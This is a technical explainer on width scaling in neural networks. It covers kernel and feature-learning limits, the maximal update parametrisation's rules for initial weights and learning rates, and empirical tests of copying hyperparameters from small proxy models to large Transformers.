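Different exponents can describe the same training run, because a factor can move between the multiplier, the initial weights and the learning rate. Adding θ to every layer's a, while subtracting θ from every b and 2θ from c, leaves training unchanged. Making the same shift to a and b in only one layer amounts to giving that layer its own learning rate, so a family with only one c can still give layers different learning rates.

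For example, a mean-field network with 10,000 hidden units has a readout multiplier of 1/10,000, initial weights of size 1 and a learning rate of 10,000η. Choosing θ = −½ turns this into a readout multiplier of 1/100, a first-layer multiplier of 100, initial weights of size 1/100 and a learning rate of η. Both versions compute the same function after every step. The second version is μP, so for one hidden layer μP and the mean-field scaling are the same thing:

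| One hidden layer, SGD | SP with rate η/n | Neural tangent | Mean-field | μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer multiplier | 1 | 1 | 1 | √n |
| Readout multiplier | 1 | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/√n |
| Initial size of first-layer weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/√n |
| Initial size of readout weights | 1/√n | 1 | 1 | 1/√n |
| Learning rate | η/n | η | ηn | η |
| Change in each hidden activation | n^(−3/2) | n^(−1/2) | Θ(1) | Θ(1) |
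| Limit | kernel | kernel | feature learning | feature learning |

Jacot and colleagues used the neural tangent parametrisation, which needs no factor of 1/n in the learning rate because its multipliers already reduce the updates. They trained their networks at a learning rate of 1.0, and remark that this resembles training an ordinary network of width 100 at 0.01.

The two kernel limits differ. In the standard parametrisation with one hidden layer, only the first term of K remains, because the first layer hardly changes. With more hidden layers, the last hidden activations change by about 1/√n under both parametrisations.

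*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* notes that few people use the neural tangent or mean-field parametrisation as such in practice. They are useful as reference points for what a very wide network can do.

### Why there is no regime in between

Yang and Hu's main theorem is that every stable and nontrivial parametrisation in the family has either a kernel limit or a feature-learning limit, but not both. A parametrisation is stable if the activations start at Θ(1) and neither they nor the outputs grow with width during training. It is nontrivial if training still changes the output in the infinite-width limit.

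The proof depends on a single exponent r, defined so that the activations of the last hidden layer change in proportion to n^(−r). Stability requires r ≥ 0. If r > 0, each activation changes so little that φ is effectively linear over that distance, and products of changes vanish as they did in the example with one hidden layer, which leaves training with a fixed kernel. If r = 0, the curvature of φ matters at any width, and no fixed kernel can describe the result. Feature learning is therefore the exceptional case, because it requires exponents that give exactly r = 0.

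Some networks break the theorem, so it isn't true by definition. In a linear network where only the first layer trains, the features change by Θ(1), yet the output remains linear in the trained weights. Yang and Hu therefore assume that φ is either tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU, though they expect the result to hold more widely. They also assume training with SGD for a number of steps that doesn't grow with width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the result to adaptive optimisers such as Adam, where the nonlinear "operator regime" replaces the kernel regime.

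The stability condition excludes standard networks trained with cross-entropy at a learning rate of 1/√n, an important case in practice, because their logits grow with width. The theorem therefore doesn't assign them to the kernel regime.

In a feature-learning limit, the untrained network must output zero. The limit is also deterministic, so infinitely wide networks with different random initial weights all learn the same function. Yoshua Bengio points out in Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* that one can therefore no longer estimate such a model's uncertainty by comparing runs with different initial weights.

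Mean-field scaling needs care in deep networks because it can make the initial signal vanish. An average of n random terms of size 1 has size about 1/√n, so a layer that averages its inputs shrinks the signal by a factor of √n. At a width of 10,000, three such layers shrink it by a factor of a million. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) identifies vanishing signals or gradients as the usual failure of mean-field scalings in deep networks. μP avoids this by keeping the ordinary initial variance of 1/n between hidden layers and reducing only the readout. It is the only stable member of the family in which every layer's update has a Θ(1) effect and the initial readout weights also pass feature changes on to the output.

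### Word embeddings and handwritten characters

Yang and Hu compared the two limits on real data, using tasks where a network has to reuse what it has learned. They calculated the infinite-width networks exactly, which was practical only for linear networks with one hidden layer. In nonlinear networks, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of training steps.

The first task was Word2Vec, an early method for turning words into vectors. The network learns to predict a word from the words around it, and its hidden activations then serve as the word's vector. The test consists of analogies such as "man is to woman as what is to queen?", which one answers by finding the word whose vector best matches man − woman + queen. Yang and Hu trained on two extracts from Wikipedia, with vocabularies of 71,291 and 142,276 words:

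| Share of analogies solved | Smaller extract | Larger extract |
|---|---|---|
| μP, width 256 | 41.58% | 54.24% |
| μP, width 1,024 | 42.56% | 55.69% |
| μP, infinite width | 43.31% | 56.45% |
| Kernel limit | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The kernel limit's score of zero follows from the theory. The test discards the readout layer and uses only the features, which are still random in this limit, so the answer is a random word from the vocabulary. In a plot of the vectors for American cities and states, the two groups are mixed together in the kernel limit, partly separated at width 64, and further separated in the infinitely wide μP network.

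The second task is a fairer test of the kernel limit because it keeps the readout layer. It uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The network sees one example each of five characters and must then classify new drawings of them, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. It first trains on many such tasks with MAML, a method that looks for initial weights that adapt well within a few SGD steps.

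The kernel limit of the linear network reached 41.68% accuracy, while a network with eight hidden units reached 64.54%. As width increased, the accuracy of μP networks rose towards that of the infinitely wide μP network. This infinitely wide network was linear but still did better than the kernel limit of a ReLU network, so on this task learning features helped more than having a nonlinear φ.

### How far the features should move

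*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) varied the initial scale directly, training networks with small or large initial weights on a continuous version of XOR, where the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two conditions holds. The training data left out one region of the possible inputs. Both kinds of network learned the rest, but only those with small initial weights also gave correct answers in the missing region. These networks had come to ignore irrelevant inputs and represented the data in few dimensions, whereas the hidden layer of the networks with large initial weights still spread the inputs over many random directions.

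One advantage of the kernel regime is speed. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* finds that the loss in these networks falls exponentially, and faster with larger initial weights. Smaller initial weights therefore generalise better on sparse problems but train more slowly. If training also penalises large weights with strength λ, the kernel phase is temporary. A network with a large initial scale α first fits the data lazily, then moves to a sparse solution after a time of about 2 log(α)/λ.

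A fixed kernel can also be good enough if it already suits the task. Jacot and colleagues mention earlier work in which kernels derived from untrained wide networks performed comparably to trained networks. Random features also reached 84.2% on CIFAR-10, though the best trained network there reached 91.0%.

A moderate amount of feature learning, between the two extremes, may work best. In *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) trained VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using many combinations of output multiplier and learning rate. They trained every network until it classified over 99% of its training images correctly, so the comparison did not include lazy networks that had not finished learning.

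Accuracy on new images fell when the multiplier was too large, as in the earlier experiments, but also when it was too small. An intermediate multiplier was best for every network tested. For one network on CIFAR-100, the best accuracy was 53.57% at the default scale and 59.76% with the output divided by 16. Someone who tuned only the learning rate would have missed this gain of about six percentage points.

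Yeom and colleagues explain this by analysing ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Early in training, the hidden units turn towards the average training example of a class, while the loss hardly falls. The smaller the initial scale, the longer this phase lasts and the more closely the units line up with that average. With limited data, the average differs slightly from the true class average, so units that line up with it too closely reproduce its error. At a large scale, the units stay too spread out and the network overfits in the ordinary way. The analysis predicts that with abundant data the problem with small scales disappears and the best initial scale tends to zero. It relies on strong assumptions about the training data and doesn't cover adaptive optimisers or data augmentation.

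The optimum may also depend on the task. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that regimes between the kernel and feature-learning extremes can generalise best for some fine-tuning tasks. The output multiplier is therefore worth tuning alongside the learning rate, and it too may carry over from small networks to large ones. In five-layer convolutional networks, Yeom and colleagues found that the best multiplier changed with width and the number of training images in close agreement with their theory, in which it falls in proportion to 1/n as the network widens.

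## The scaling rules of the maximal update parametrisation

The maximal update parametrisation (μP) gives each layer its own initial variance and learning rate, and one can work out all of them by counting powers of the width n. *Tensor Programs V* starts from three requirements that should hold throughout training:

- The entries of every activation vector are Θ(1).
- The network's output does not grow with width, although it may start near zero.
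- Every layer's weights change as much as they can without making the activations or the output diverge.

Activations and outputs that neither explode nor vanish stay within the range that low-precision arithmetic can represent. The requirement on the weights also matters, because a hidden layer with frozen weights still passes on changes from the layer below, so its activations would change by Θ(1) even though it had learned nothing.

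### How large the weights and their changes can be

A sum of n terms grows like √n when the signs are random and like n when they match. These two growth rates are enough to determine the size of every weight and every update in the network with three matrices.

In the hidden layer W₂, each output sums n terms. The initial weights are random, so they can have size 1/√n (variance 1/n). The updates line up with the inputs, so each weight may change by only about 1/n.

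The random part of the sum grows no faster than √n, even though training makes the inputs to W₂ depend on its initial weights. This is because a random n × n matrix with entries of size 1/√n can stretch a vector by a factor of at most about 2, however wide the network is.

If the readout weights W₃ started at size 1/√n, as in the standard parametrisation (SP), the initial output would be Θ(1). But training pushes the last hidden activations in the direction of these weights, since that changes the output fastest. The change in the output would then contain n products of size 1/√n with the same sign, which add up to √n. To prevent this, the readout weights must start at size 1/n (variance 1/n²). Their updates line up with the activations, so the updates must also have size 1/n.

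The embedding layer W₁ adds up a fixed number of terms, so its weights and their updates can both be Θ(1).

### Learning rates for SGD and Adam

Under SGD, the right learning rate is the desired change in a weight divided by the size of its gradient. The gradients follow from working backwards from the output, assuming that the loss changes with the output at a rate of Θ(1):

- The gradient of a readout weight is this rate times an activation, which is Θ(1).
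- The gradient of a last hidden activation is the rate times a readout weight, which is 1/n. Multiplying by an input activation gives the gradient of a hidden weight, also 1/n.
- Going back through W₂ means adding n products of size 1/√n × 1/n with random signs. The result is again 1/n, and so is the gradient of an embedding weight.

The SGD learning rates are therefore (1/n) ÷ 1 = 1/n for the readout layer, (1/n) ÷ (1/n) = 1 for the hidden layer, and 1 ÷ (1/n) = n for the embedding layer.

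With standard initial weights, the corresponding learning rates were 1/n for the readout, 1/√n for the hidden layers and √n for the embedding. The embedding and hidden rates are √n times higher in μP because the readout weights start √n times smaller, which makes the gradients in all earlier layers √n times smaller.

Adam is simpler because its steps are about as large as the learning rate. The learning rate therefore equals the desired change, which is 1 for the embedding layer and 1/n for the other two.

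Yang and colleagues give the result in terms of fan-in and fan-out, beside the corresponding rules for SP:

| | Embedding layer and biases | Hidden layers | Readout layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance, SP | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in |
| Initial variance, μP | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in² |
| SGD learning rate, SP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SGD learning rate, μP | fan-out | 1 | 1/fan-in |
| Adam learning rate, SP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
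| Adam learning rate, μP | 1 | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in |

A tuned constant multiplies each entry. Biases and the trainable weights of LayerNorm count as embedding weights whose input is always 1.

In Yang and colleagues' definitions, SP and μP give hidden layers the same initial variance, which scales as 1/fan-in. A later practical guide to μP from EleutherAI and Cerebras lists a hidden variance for SP that doesn't depend on width, which makes the 1/fan-in rule look like one of μP's changes. Some training code does use a fixed variance like this. Kalra and Barkeshli use another convention, in which SP already includes a learning rate of 1/n for every layer, so in their comparison μP raises the embedding layer's learning rate and leaves the hidden layers' unchanged.

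The small linear network from the one-step example shows the SGD rules at work. It has first-layer weights uᵢ, second-layer weights vᵢ, an input and a target of 1, and an initial output that happens to be 0. In μP, the vᵢ start with variance 1/n² and have the learning rate η/n, while the uᵢ start with variance 1 and have the learning rate ηn. After one step the output is

(η/n) · (u₁² + … + uₙ²) + ηn · (v₁² + … + vₙ²) ≈ η + η

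The output is about 2η at any width, so η = 0.5 reaches the target at widths 256 and 4,096. Each layer contributes half the change, and a typical weight in either layer moves by about half its initial size. The first layer hardly moved under SP with a learning rate proportional to 1/n.

The same counting works for other optimisers. Adafactor rescales each update to match the overall size of the weight matrix. In a hidden layer the weights have size 1/√n, so the updates do too, and the learning rate has to fall like 1/√n to bring them down to 1/n. Without this correction Adafactor's updates are too large by a factor of √n, whereas Adam's are too large by a factor of n. Yang and colleagues suggest that this difference may partly explain why Google could train its T5 language models, which used Adafactor, with the same settings from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, while OpenAI had to lower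 the learning rate for the larger GPT-3 models, which used Adam.

### Shared embeddings and attention

Many Transformers use one matrix as both the embedding and the readout layer. We can't apply the table directly to this matrix, because it requires an initial variance of 1 for the embedding and 1/n² for the readout. Moving a factor of 1/n from the readout weights into a fixed multiplier removes the conflict. The weights then start at size 1, and the network divides the logits by n. Under the rules for exchanging multipliers and learning rates, the readout's learning rate becomes constant for Adam and proportional to n for SGD, as for the embedding layer.

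This version and several others in use are equivalent to the one in the table. Kalra and Barkeshli warn that the equivalence can fail if the training code modifies the gradients, for example by clipping large ones.

For transformers, μP also changes the scaling in attention. It divides the dot product of queries and keys by d, their dimension in each attention head, instead of √d, because training makes queries and keys correlated. Yang and colleagues state the general rule that a network needs a multiplier of 1/fan-in wherever it turns a vector whose dimension grows with width into a fixed number of outputs, unless the weights themselves are correspondingly small.

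Kalra and Barkeshli point out that the dot product of queries and keys grows at a rate between √d and d, and that this rate can change during training, so neither divisor is exactly right. Dividing by d is the cautious choice because it keeps the logits bounded even if queries and keys line up completely. At the start of training, though, queries and keys are almost unrelated, so dividing by d makes the logits only about 1/√d, and each token attends almost equally to all the others.

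The change matters only if d grows. Engineers can also widen a Transformer by adding attention heads of the same size, as OpenAI did in the GPT-3 family, and the divisor then stays the same.

### Base width

One can choose μP's constants so that it agrees with SP at any one width, called the base width, n₀. In the formulas, n/n₀ takes the place of the extra factors of n that distinguish μP from SP. For a Transformer trained with Adam, this gives:

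hidden learning rate = η₀ · n₀/n

readout learning rate = η₀ · n₀/n

readout initial variance = (1/n) · (n₀/n)

attention multiplier = √d₀/d

Here η₀ is the base learning rate and d₀ is the length of the query and key vectors at the base width. At n = n₀ every correction equals 1, and the network trains exactly as it would in SP.

Yang and colleagues describe two ways to choose the base width. An engineer who has already tuned a small network can use its width, so that all its settings remain valid and μP takes effect only as the network grows. Alternatively, the engineer can use the width of the large target network. The target is then an ordinary SP network, and μP determines how to shrink it for tuning.

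The base width can differ from the proxy's width. With a base width of 128, a proxy of width 256 trains its hidden layers at a learning rate of η₀/2, and a target of width 4,096 trains them at η₀/32. The proxy's rate is still 16 times the target's, as it would be with a base width of 256, and tuning η₀ on the proxy compensates for the change of base.

### Enlarging a Transformer from width 256 to 4,096

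Suppose an engineer tunes a Transformer with Adam at a base width of 256, finds that a base learning rate of 0.006 works best, and enlarges the model to width 4,096, so the width ratio m is 16. These widths and the learning rate come from Yang and colleagues' GPT-3 experiment, but the initial weights here follow the plain 1/fan-in rule, without the extra constants that the team tuned. The inner layer that processes each token is four times as wide as the model, so it grows from 1,024 to 16,384 units.

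| Part of the network | Initial standard deviation, 256 → 4,096 | Learning rate, 256 → 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Token and position embeddings | 1 → 1 | 0.006 → 0.006 |
| LayerNorm weights | all start at exactly 1 | 0.006 → 0.006 |
| Query, key, value and output matrices of attention | 0.0625 → 0.0156 | 0.006 → 0.000375 |
| Matrix into the inner layer | 0.0625 → 0.0156 | 0.006 → 0.000375 |
| Matrix out of the inner layer | 0.0313 → 0.0078 | 0.006 → 0.000375 |
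| Readout layer | 0.0625 → 0.0039 | 0.006 → 0.000375 |

The embeddings and LayerNorm weights keep their settings. In the hidden layers, the initial standard deviation falls by a factor of √16 = 4 and the learning rate by a factor of 16. In the readout layer, both fall by a factor of 16. SP would use the same initial weights except in the readout layer, where the standard deviation would be 0.0156. It would keep the learning rate at 0.006 everywhere.

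If a hidden unit has 256 inputs of size 1 and all the terms in the change have the same sign, one Adam step changes its output by 256 × 0.006 ≈ 1.5. In the large network, the change is 4,096 × 0.000375 ≈ 1.5. With SP's learning rate, it would be 4,096 × 0.006 ≈ 25.

However, individual weights change less relative to their initial size in the large network. One step is about 9.6% of a typical initial weight in the small network's attention matrices and 2.4% in the large one's. The activations still change by the same amount because each one sums more terms in the large network.

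If the small network has four attention heads with d = 64, μP divides its attention logits by 8. If the large network also has four heads, each with d = 1,024, μP divides its logits by 128, while SP would divide them by 32. If the large network instead has 64 heads with d = 64, μP still divides by 8.

The initial output logits differ in size between the two networks, at about √256 × 0.0625 = 1 in the small one and √4,096 × 0.0039 = 0.25 in the large one. A difference like this can shift the best settings, so Yang and colleagues recommend starting the readout weights at zero, which satisfies the rules at any width. They recommend the same for the query matrices, since all attention logits then start at zero. Hidden matrices in general can't start at zero, because they would block the signal.

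### Tuning the proxy and copying its settings

In use, the procedure has three steps:

1. Set up the proxy and the target in μP with the same base width.
2. Tune the proxy by training it many times with different constants.
3. Copy the best constants to the target, let the parametrisation convert them, and train the target once.

Yang and colleagues found it sufficient to tune one base learning rate, one scale for the initial weights, and one multiplier each for the embeddings, the attention logits and the output logits, though every layer could have its own tuned constants. For their GPT-3 proxy, they found that the learning rate and the initial scale mattered most. They set the initial scale to 2.5 and the embedding multiplier to 10, and left most of the other multipliers at 1.

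The proxy can't be arbitrarily small. For language models, Yang and colleagues suggest a width of at least about 256, 4 layers, a batch size of 32, texts of 128 tokens and 5,000 training steps. They also advise against shrinking the size of each attention head, d, along with everything else. In one translation model, a proxy with d = 8 gave such noisy results that the best attention multiplier did not transfer reliably. With d at 128 or more, the curves for narrow and wide networks lined up. A d of 32 is usually enough.

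The choice of φ can also affect transfer. Activations fluctuate more in narrow networks, so a function such as tanh, which flattens out for large inputs, reaches its flat parts more often there. This makes the gradients in the proxy too small and shifts the settings that work best for it. Yang and colleagues therefore prefer ReLU where there is a choice.

They do not expect every setting to transfer:

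| Settings | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
| Learning rate and its schedule, momentum, Adam's averaging constants, initial variances, multipliers | The best values carry over to wider networks |
| Dropout, weight decay | The best values do not carry over well |
| Depth, batch size, text length, number of training steps | These may differ between proxy and target, within limits, but only experiments on Transformers support this |

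Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, mainly serve to prevent overfitting. How much of them a network needs depends on the amount of data as well as the network's size, but μP accounts only for width. The learning rate and batch size can also affect overfitting, so Yang and colleagues warn that copying settings may not be enough when fine-tuning a pretrained model on a small dataset.

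In common versions of Adam, the strength of weight decay per step is the product of the learning rate and a decay constant. Yang and colleagues keep this constant the same at every width, so the decay per step in the hidden layers weakens as those layers' learning rate falls with width. Kalra and Barkeshli instead multiply the constant by the width ratio, which leaves the decay per step unchanged. In the example above, this would raise the constant from 0.1 to 1.6.

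### The coordinate check

μP is easy to implement incorrectly because standard software assumes SP. A wrong exponent produces no error message and has no effect at the base width. Yang and colleagues therefore propose a coordinate check, which involves training networks of several widths for a few steps and plotting the average size of the entries in each activation vector against width. If the implementation is correct, the curves are roughly flat. A rising curve means some part of the network learns too fast at large widths, and a falling curve usually means some part learns too slowly.

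EleutherAI showed what particular mistakes look like by adding μP's rules one at a time to a two-layer GPT-2 with shared embeddings. It trained each version for ten steps at several widths, with five random seeds:

| Rules in place | Result as width grows |
|---|---|
| None (fixed initial variance and learning rate) | Activations grow in proportion to width |
| Hidden initial variance divided by m | Hidden activations start at the right size but grow after each update |
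| Hidden learning rate also divided by m | Hidden activations stay flat, but output logits grow |
| Output logits also divided by √m | Logits start at the right size but grow after a few steps |
| Output logits divided by m instead | All curves are flat |
| Attention logits also divided by d | Hardly any further change |

The check has to include some training, as the version with √m shows. At initialisation, this version looks better than the correct rule because its logits stay the same size at every width. They grow with width only once the activations line up with the readout weights. Even ten steps were too few to show a clear benefit from the new attention scaling, because queries and keys become correlated later in training, so a short check can miss a mistake in that scaling.

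Other mistakes come from the surrounding code. A learning-rate schedule may overwrite the layers' separate rates with a single value, or a custom initialisation may replace the one that μP requires. Software for μP typically identifies which dimensions grow by comparing the target model with a base model. If the engineer forgets to vary one of these dimensions, such as the size of the inner layer, the software treats it as fixed and doesn't scale the corresponding weights.

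A fixed ε in Adam can also reduce the step sizes as the width n grows, because gradients in the embedding and hidden layers shrink like 1/n in μP and eventually become small relative to ε. In that case, Yang and colleagues recommend scaling ε like 1/n if the code adds it after taking the square root.

A plot can be flat even when some layers are not learning. Chickering (2025), in *The Spectral Maximal Update Parameterization in Theory and Practice*, ran the check on a GPT-2-style model whose hidden layers had a learning rate of zero, and the curves still looked mostly correct. This happens because, as explained at the start of the derivation, the random initial weights pass on changes from the embedding layer at the right size. Measuring the spectral norm of the weight updates (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector) reveals the mistake.

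μP predicts that activations at the same step have similar sizes in networks of different widths. Their size may still change from one step to the next, and Chickering also notes that people often misread the plots on this point.

Sweeping the learning rate at several widths is a more direct test, and it can take little compute. EleutherAI's smallest version trains two-layer models on about a million tokens of Shakespeare and runs overnight on a laptop chip. Another warning sign is a wide network with a higher training loss than a narrow one at the same step, which should not happen in μP apart from random variation.

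### What the derivation assumes

Yang and colleagues argue that μP is the only parametrisation in its family that allows the best learning rate to transfer across widths. Stable activations alone do not imply transfer, so they consider what each layer's learning rate does in an infinitely wide network. In a kernel limit the features stay fixed, so tuning such a network is a poor guide to tuning a finite network that learns features. In other feature-learning parametrisations, the weights of at least one layer stop moving as the width goes to infinity, so that layer's learning rate has no effect in the limit, although it still matters in any finite network. Every layer's learning rate keeps its role only in μP. The argument is informal, and Kalra and Barkeshli note that a proof for general networks is still missing.

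The exponents also depend on assumptions that real training often violates. One is that updates line up fully with the inputs they multiply. Kalra and Barkeshli express alignment as an exponent, which is ½ if the terms of a sum have random signs and 1 if they all reinforce each other. The derivation uses 1, but Everett and colleagues found that the exponent usually stays well below that. If it were 0.75 for the hidden layers, making the network 16 times wider would require dividing their Adam learning rate by 16^0.75 = 8, and μP's factor of 16 would reduce it more than necessary.

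The derivation also assumes that the dataset and the number of training steps stay fixed as the width n goes to infinity. This doesn't hold for large language models, because their number of parameters grows roughly like n² and developers often increase the training data in proportion. At a constant batch size, a network 16 times as wide then trains for about 256 times as many steps. Small differences between the two networks can build up over that many steps, so the derivation no longer guarantees that they train alike.

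## Tests of copying settings from small models to large ones

Real training violates the assumptions behind μP, so only experiments can show whether settings tuned on a small model work on a large one. In the first such tests, *Tensor Programs V* repeated its learning-rate sweeps on the CIFAR-10 classifier and the WikiText-2 Transformer with μP in place of the standard parametrisation (SP). The best learning rate now stayed roughly the same up to a width of 8,192, and at any fixed rate wider networks did at least as well as narrower ones.

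However, both networks were small enough to tune directly. A more practical test is whether tuning a proxy gives a better large model than spending the same computation on tuning the large model itself.

### Translation, BERT and GPT-3

Yang and colleagues tried this first on IWSLT14, a benchmark for translation from German to English. The target was a Transformer with 40 million parameters. The proxy had a quarter of its width and 4 million parameters. They searched at random over the learning rate and two multipliers, and for the price of five combinations on the target they could try 64 on the proxy. They repeated each search 25 times to see how much depended on luck. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one:

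| Method | Combinations per search | 25th percentile | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning the target directly | 5 | 33.62 | 35.00 | 35.45 |
| Tuning the proxy, μP | 64 | 35.27 | 35.33 | 35.53 |
| Tuning the proxy, SP | 64 | diverged | diverged | diverged |

The translation software's default settings scored 35.40, so μP mainly made the search more reliable, raising the median score by only 0.33 but the 25th percentile by 1.65. When both methods tried the same number of combinations of settings, tuning the target model directly worked slightly better, so μP's advantage came from the proxy needing less compute. On a larger English-to-German task, with a 211-million-parameter target and a 15-million-parameter proxy, the median μP search scored 26.34 and the default settings scored 26.40. Two of the three direct searches diverged.

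The next target was BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters that learns by filling in missing words. Yang and colleagues trained a 13-million-parameter proxy with 256 combinations of settings, each for a tenth of the full number of steps. The whole search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With the copied settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, against 1.731 with the published settings, and its accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 86.3% to 87.0%. Copying settings from the same search to BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters, lowered its loss from 1.995 to 1.970.

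Copying the proxy's settings in SP made both BERT models diverge, as it had in translation. But this is a weak baseline, since engineers who use SP normally lower the learning rate for a larger model. The experiments show that copying settings without adjustment fails in SP and gives good settings in μP, but they don't show how μP compares with SP when the learning rate is sensibly lowered.

The largest test used the GPT-3 design with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The proxy had a width of 256 and 40 million parameters, 168 times fewer, and tuning it cost 7% of the computation for training the target. For comparison, the team trained another 6.7-billion-parameter model with the original GPT-3 settings:

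| | μP, 6.7 billion | Original settings, 6.7 billion | Published GPT-3, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.98 | 2.03 | not comparable |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage), no examples given | 73.5% | 70.8% | 72.5% |
| LAMBADA, several examples given | 74.7% | 77.1% | 81.3% |
| HellaSwag (most plausible continuation), no examples given | 72.0% | 66.7% | 70.9% |

Over the full set of tests, the μP model did about as well as the published model twice its size. However, the two 6.7-billion-parameter models differed in more than their settings. The μP model used relative attention, which depends on the distance between tokens, while the comparison model used absolute positions by mistake. The μP model also diverged often in 16-bit arithmetic, so the team trained it in 32-bit and left the comparison model in 16-bit. Some of the improvement may come from these differences, and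 the team didn't have the resources to repeat the comparison.

Nobody swept the learning rate at 6.7 billion parameters, so the result shows that the copied rate was good but not that it was the best.

### An independent study with up to 10 billion parameters

Lingle (2024) ran the missing sweeps in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, training Transformers of widths 128, 512 and 2,048 on up to 33 billion tokens of web text. The largest had 1.2 billion parameters. At each width, Lingle tested five base learning rates, each four times the last, then repeated the sweep with one feature of the design changed.

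In plain μP, the best rate was the same at all three widths. Most changes to the design preserved this, but some did not:

| Change to the design | Did the best rate at width 128 carry over? |
|---|---|
| Biases, normalised embeddings, query matrices starting at zero, standard initial variance in the readout layer | Yes |
| SwiGLU or squared ReLU as φ, keys and values shared between attention heads, cosine schedule | Yes |
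| Batches four times larger or smaller, with the learning rate doubled or halved to match | Yes |
| Trainable weights in the normalisation layers | No |
| Attention logits divided by √d instead of d | No, except with 32-bit arithmetic and an average over three runs |
| Lion, an optimiser whose steps all have the same size | No in single runs, yes in an average over three |
| Standard weight decay of 0.1 | No, though the two larger widths agreed with each other |

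The attention result is surprising because every head had d = 128 at every width, so dividing by d or by √d differs only by a constant factor of about 11, and both choices satisfy μP. The proxy's width of 128 is also below the minimum of about 256 that Yang and colleagues recommend. In a proxy this narrow, rounding errors, random variation and constants that the theory ignores can apparently shift the best learning rate.

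Trainable normalisation weights are a more serious problem because many Transformers have them. Lingle used the constant learning rate that μP prescribes for these weights, but the best rate still changed with width. A simple remedy is to leave the weights out, since the largest models did better without them.

Lingle also ran a conventional SP Transformer, with biases, trainable normalisation weights and the usual attention scaling. Its validation losses show what happens to someone who copies a rate without correcting it:

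| Width | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.004 | Rate 0.016 | Rate 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.841 | 3.757 | **3.706** | 3.879 |
| 512 | 3.013 | **2.967** | 2.987 | 3.383 |
| 2,048 | **2.738** | 2.902 | 7.247 | 7.477 |

The network of width 2,048 barely trains at the learning rate that works best for width 128. Between these two widths, the best rate falls by a factor of 16, the same factor as 1/n. The true best rate at width 2,048 could be lower still, because the best rate found there was the lowest one tested. The best SP loss was higher than the best μP loss at every width, although the two designs also differed in their biases and normalisation weights.

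Finally, Lingle trained four models of up to 10 billion parameters, each on 190 billion tokens:

| Parameters | Width | Base rate 0.004 | Base rate 0.016 | Base rate 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 128 | 3.791 | **3.766** | 3.814 |
| 40 million | 512 | 3.016 | **2.983** | 3.004 |
| 600 million | 2,048 | 2.513 | **2.459** | 2.466 |
| 10 billion | 8,192 | 2.238 | **2.167** | 2.169 |

This is better evidence for transfer than the GPT-3 experiment because it includes a learning-rate sweep on the target model, but the sweep is coarse. At 10 billion parameters, the losses in the last two columns are almost equal, and a finer sweep showed that the best rate drifted slightly with width. These runs used standard weight decay, and the drift shrank when Lingle omitted weight decay from the proxy.

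### Fitting a formula to small runs

The main rival to μP keeps SP and one learning rate for all layers. Engineers train many small models, find the best rate for each, and fit a formula that they extend to the large model. Lingle gives the *DeepSeek LLM* report (2024) as an example, in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek expressed the best learning rate and batch size as functions of the total training computation. Other formulas use the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D separately:

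best learning rate = C · N^(−a) · D^(−b)

The constants C, a and b come from the small runs. Taking logarithms makes the formula linear, so it is easy to fit.

Kalra and Barkeshli point out that one can rewrite any fitted law as a parametrisation in which the best setting stays roughly constant. If the best learning rate falls like N^(−0.2), for instance, one can define the learning rate as η₀ · N^(−0.2), and η₀ then transfers. In practice, unlike μP, a fitted law takes its exponents from measurements, usually gives every layer the same rate, and can include the amount of training data.

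### The comparison by Zhou and colleagues

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared the two approaches and found that fitting worked better. The team, mostly at Shanghai AI Laboratory, used mixture-of-experts models, which replace the inner layer of a Transformer block with many parallel layers called experts. A small router matrix selects a few experts for each token, so the model can have many parameters but use only a fraction of them at a time.

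All models trained with AdamW, a common version of Adam with weight decay, and with a constant learning rate after a short warm-up. A constant rate makes fitting cheaper. Schedules that lower the rate towards a planned end need a separate run for each amount of data, whereas one constant-rate run gives a usable loss at every point along the way. The team derived its law in four steps:

1. They trained models with 550 million, 1 billion, 2 billion and 3 billion parameters at six or seven learning rates each, on about 120 billion tokens.
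2. For each run, they fitted a curve of the form L₀ + A · D^(−γ) to the loss, and used it to estimate the loss with more data.
3. For each model size and amount of data, they fitted a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of the learning rate. Its lowest point gave the best rate.
4. They fitted the formula above to all these best rates.

The result was a = 0.22 and b = 0.35. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten lowers the best rate by a factor of 1.7, and multiplying the amount of data by ten lowers it by a factor of 2.2. Depth and width grew together in these models, so N was roughly proportional to n². The best rate therefore fell with width as n^(−0.44), close to the 1/√n that Haas and colleagues had found for ordinary GPTs.

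For μP, the team tuned the learning rate and initial scale on proxies with 2 billion parameters, then applied the usual rules for width and recent extensions of μP for depth, weight decay and training length. The two target models had 4 billion parameters (530 million active per token) and 12 billion (1.3 billion active), and each trained on 500 billion tokens.

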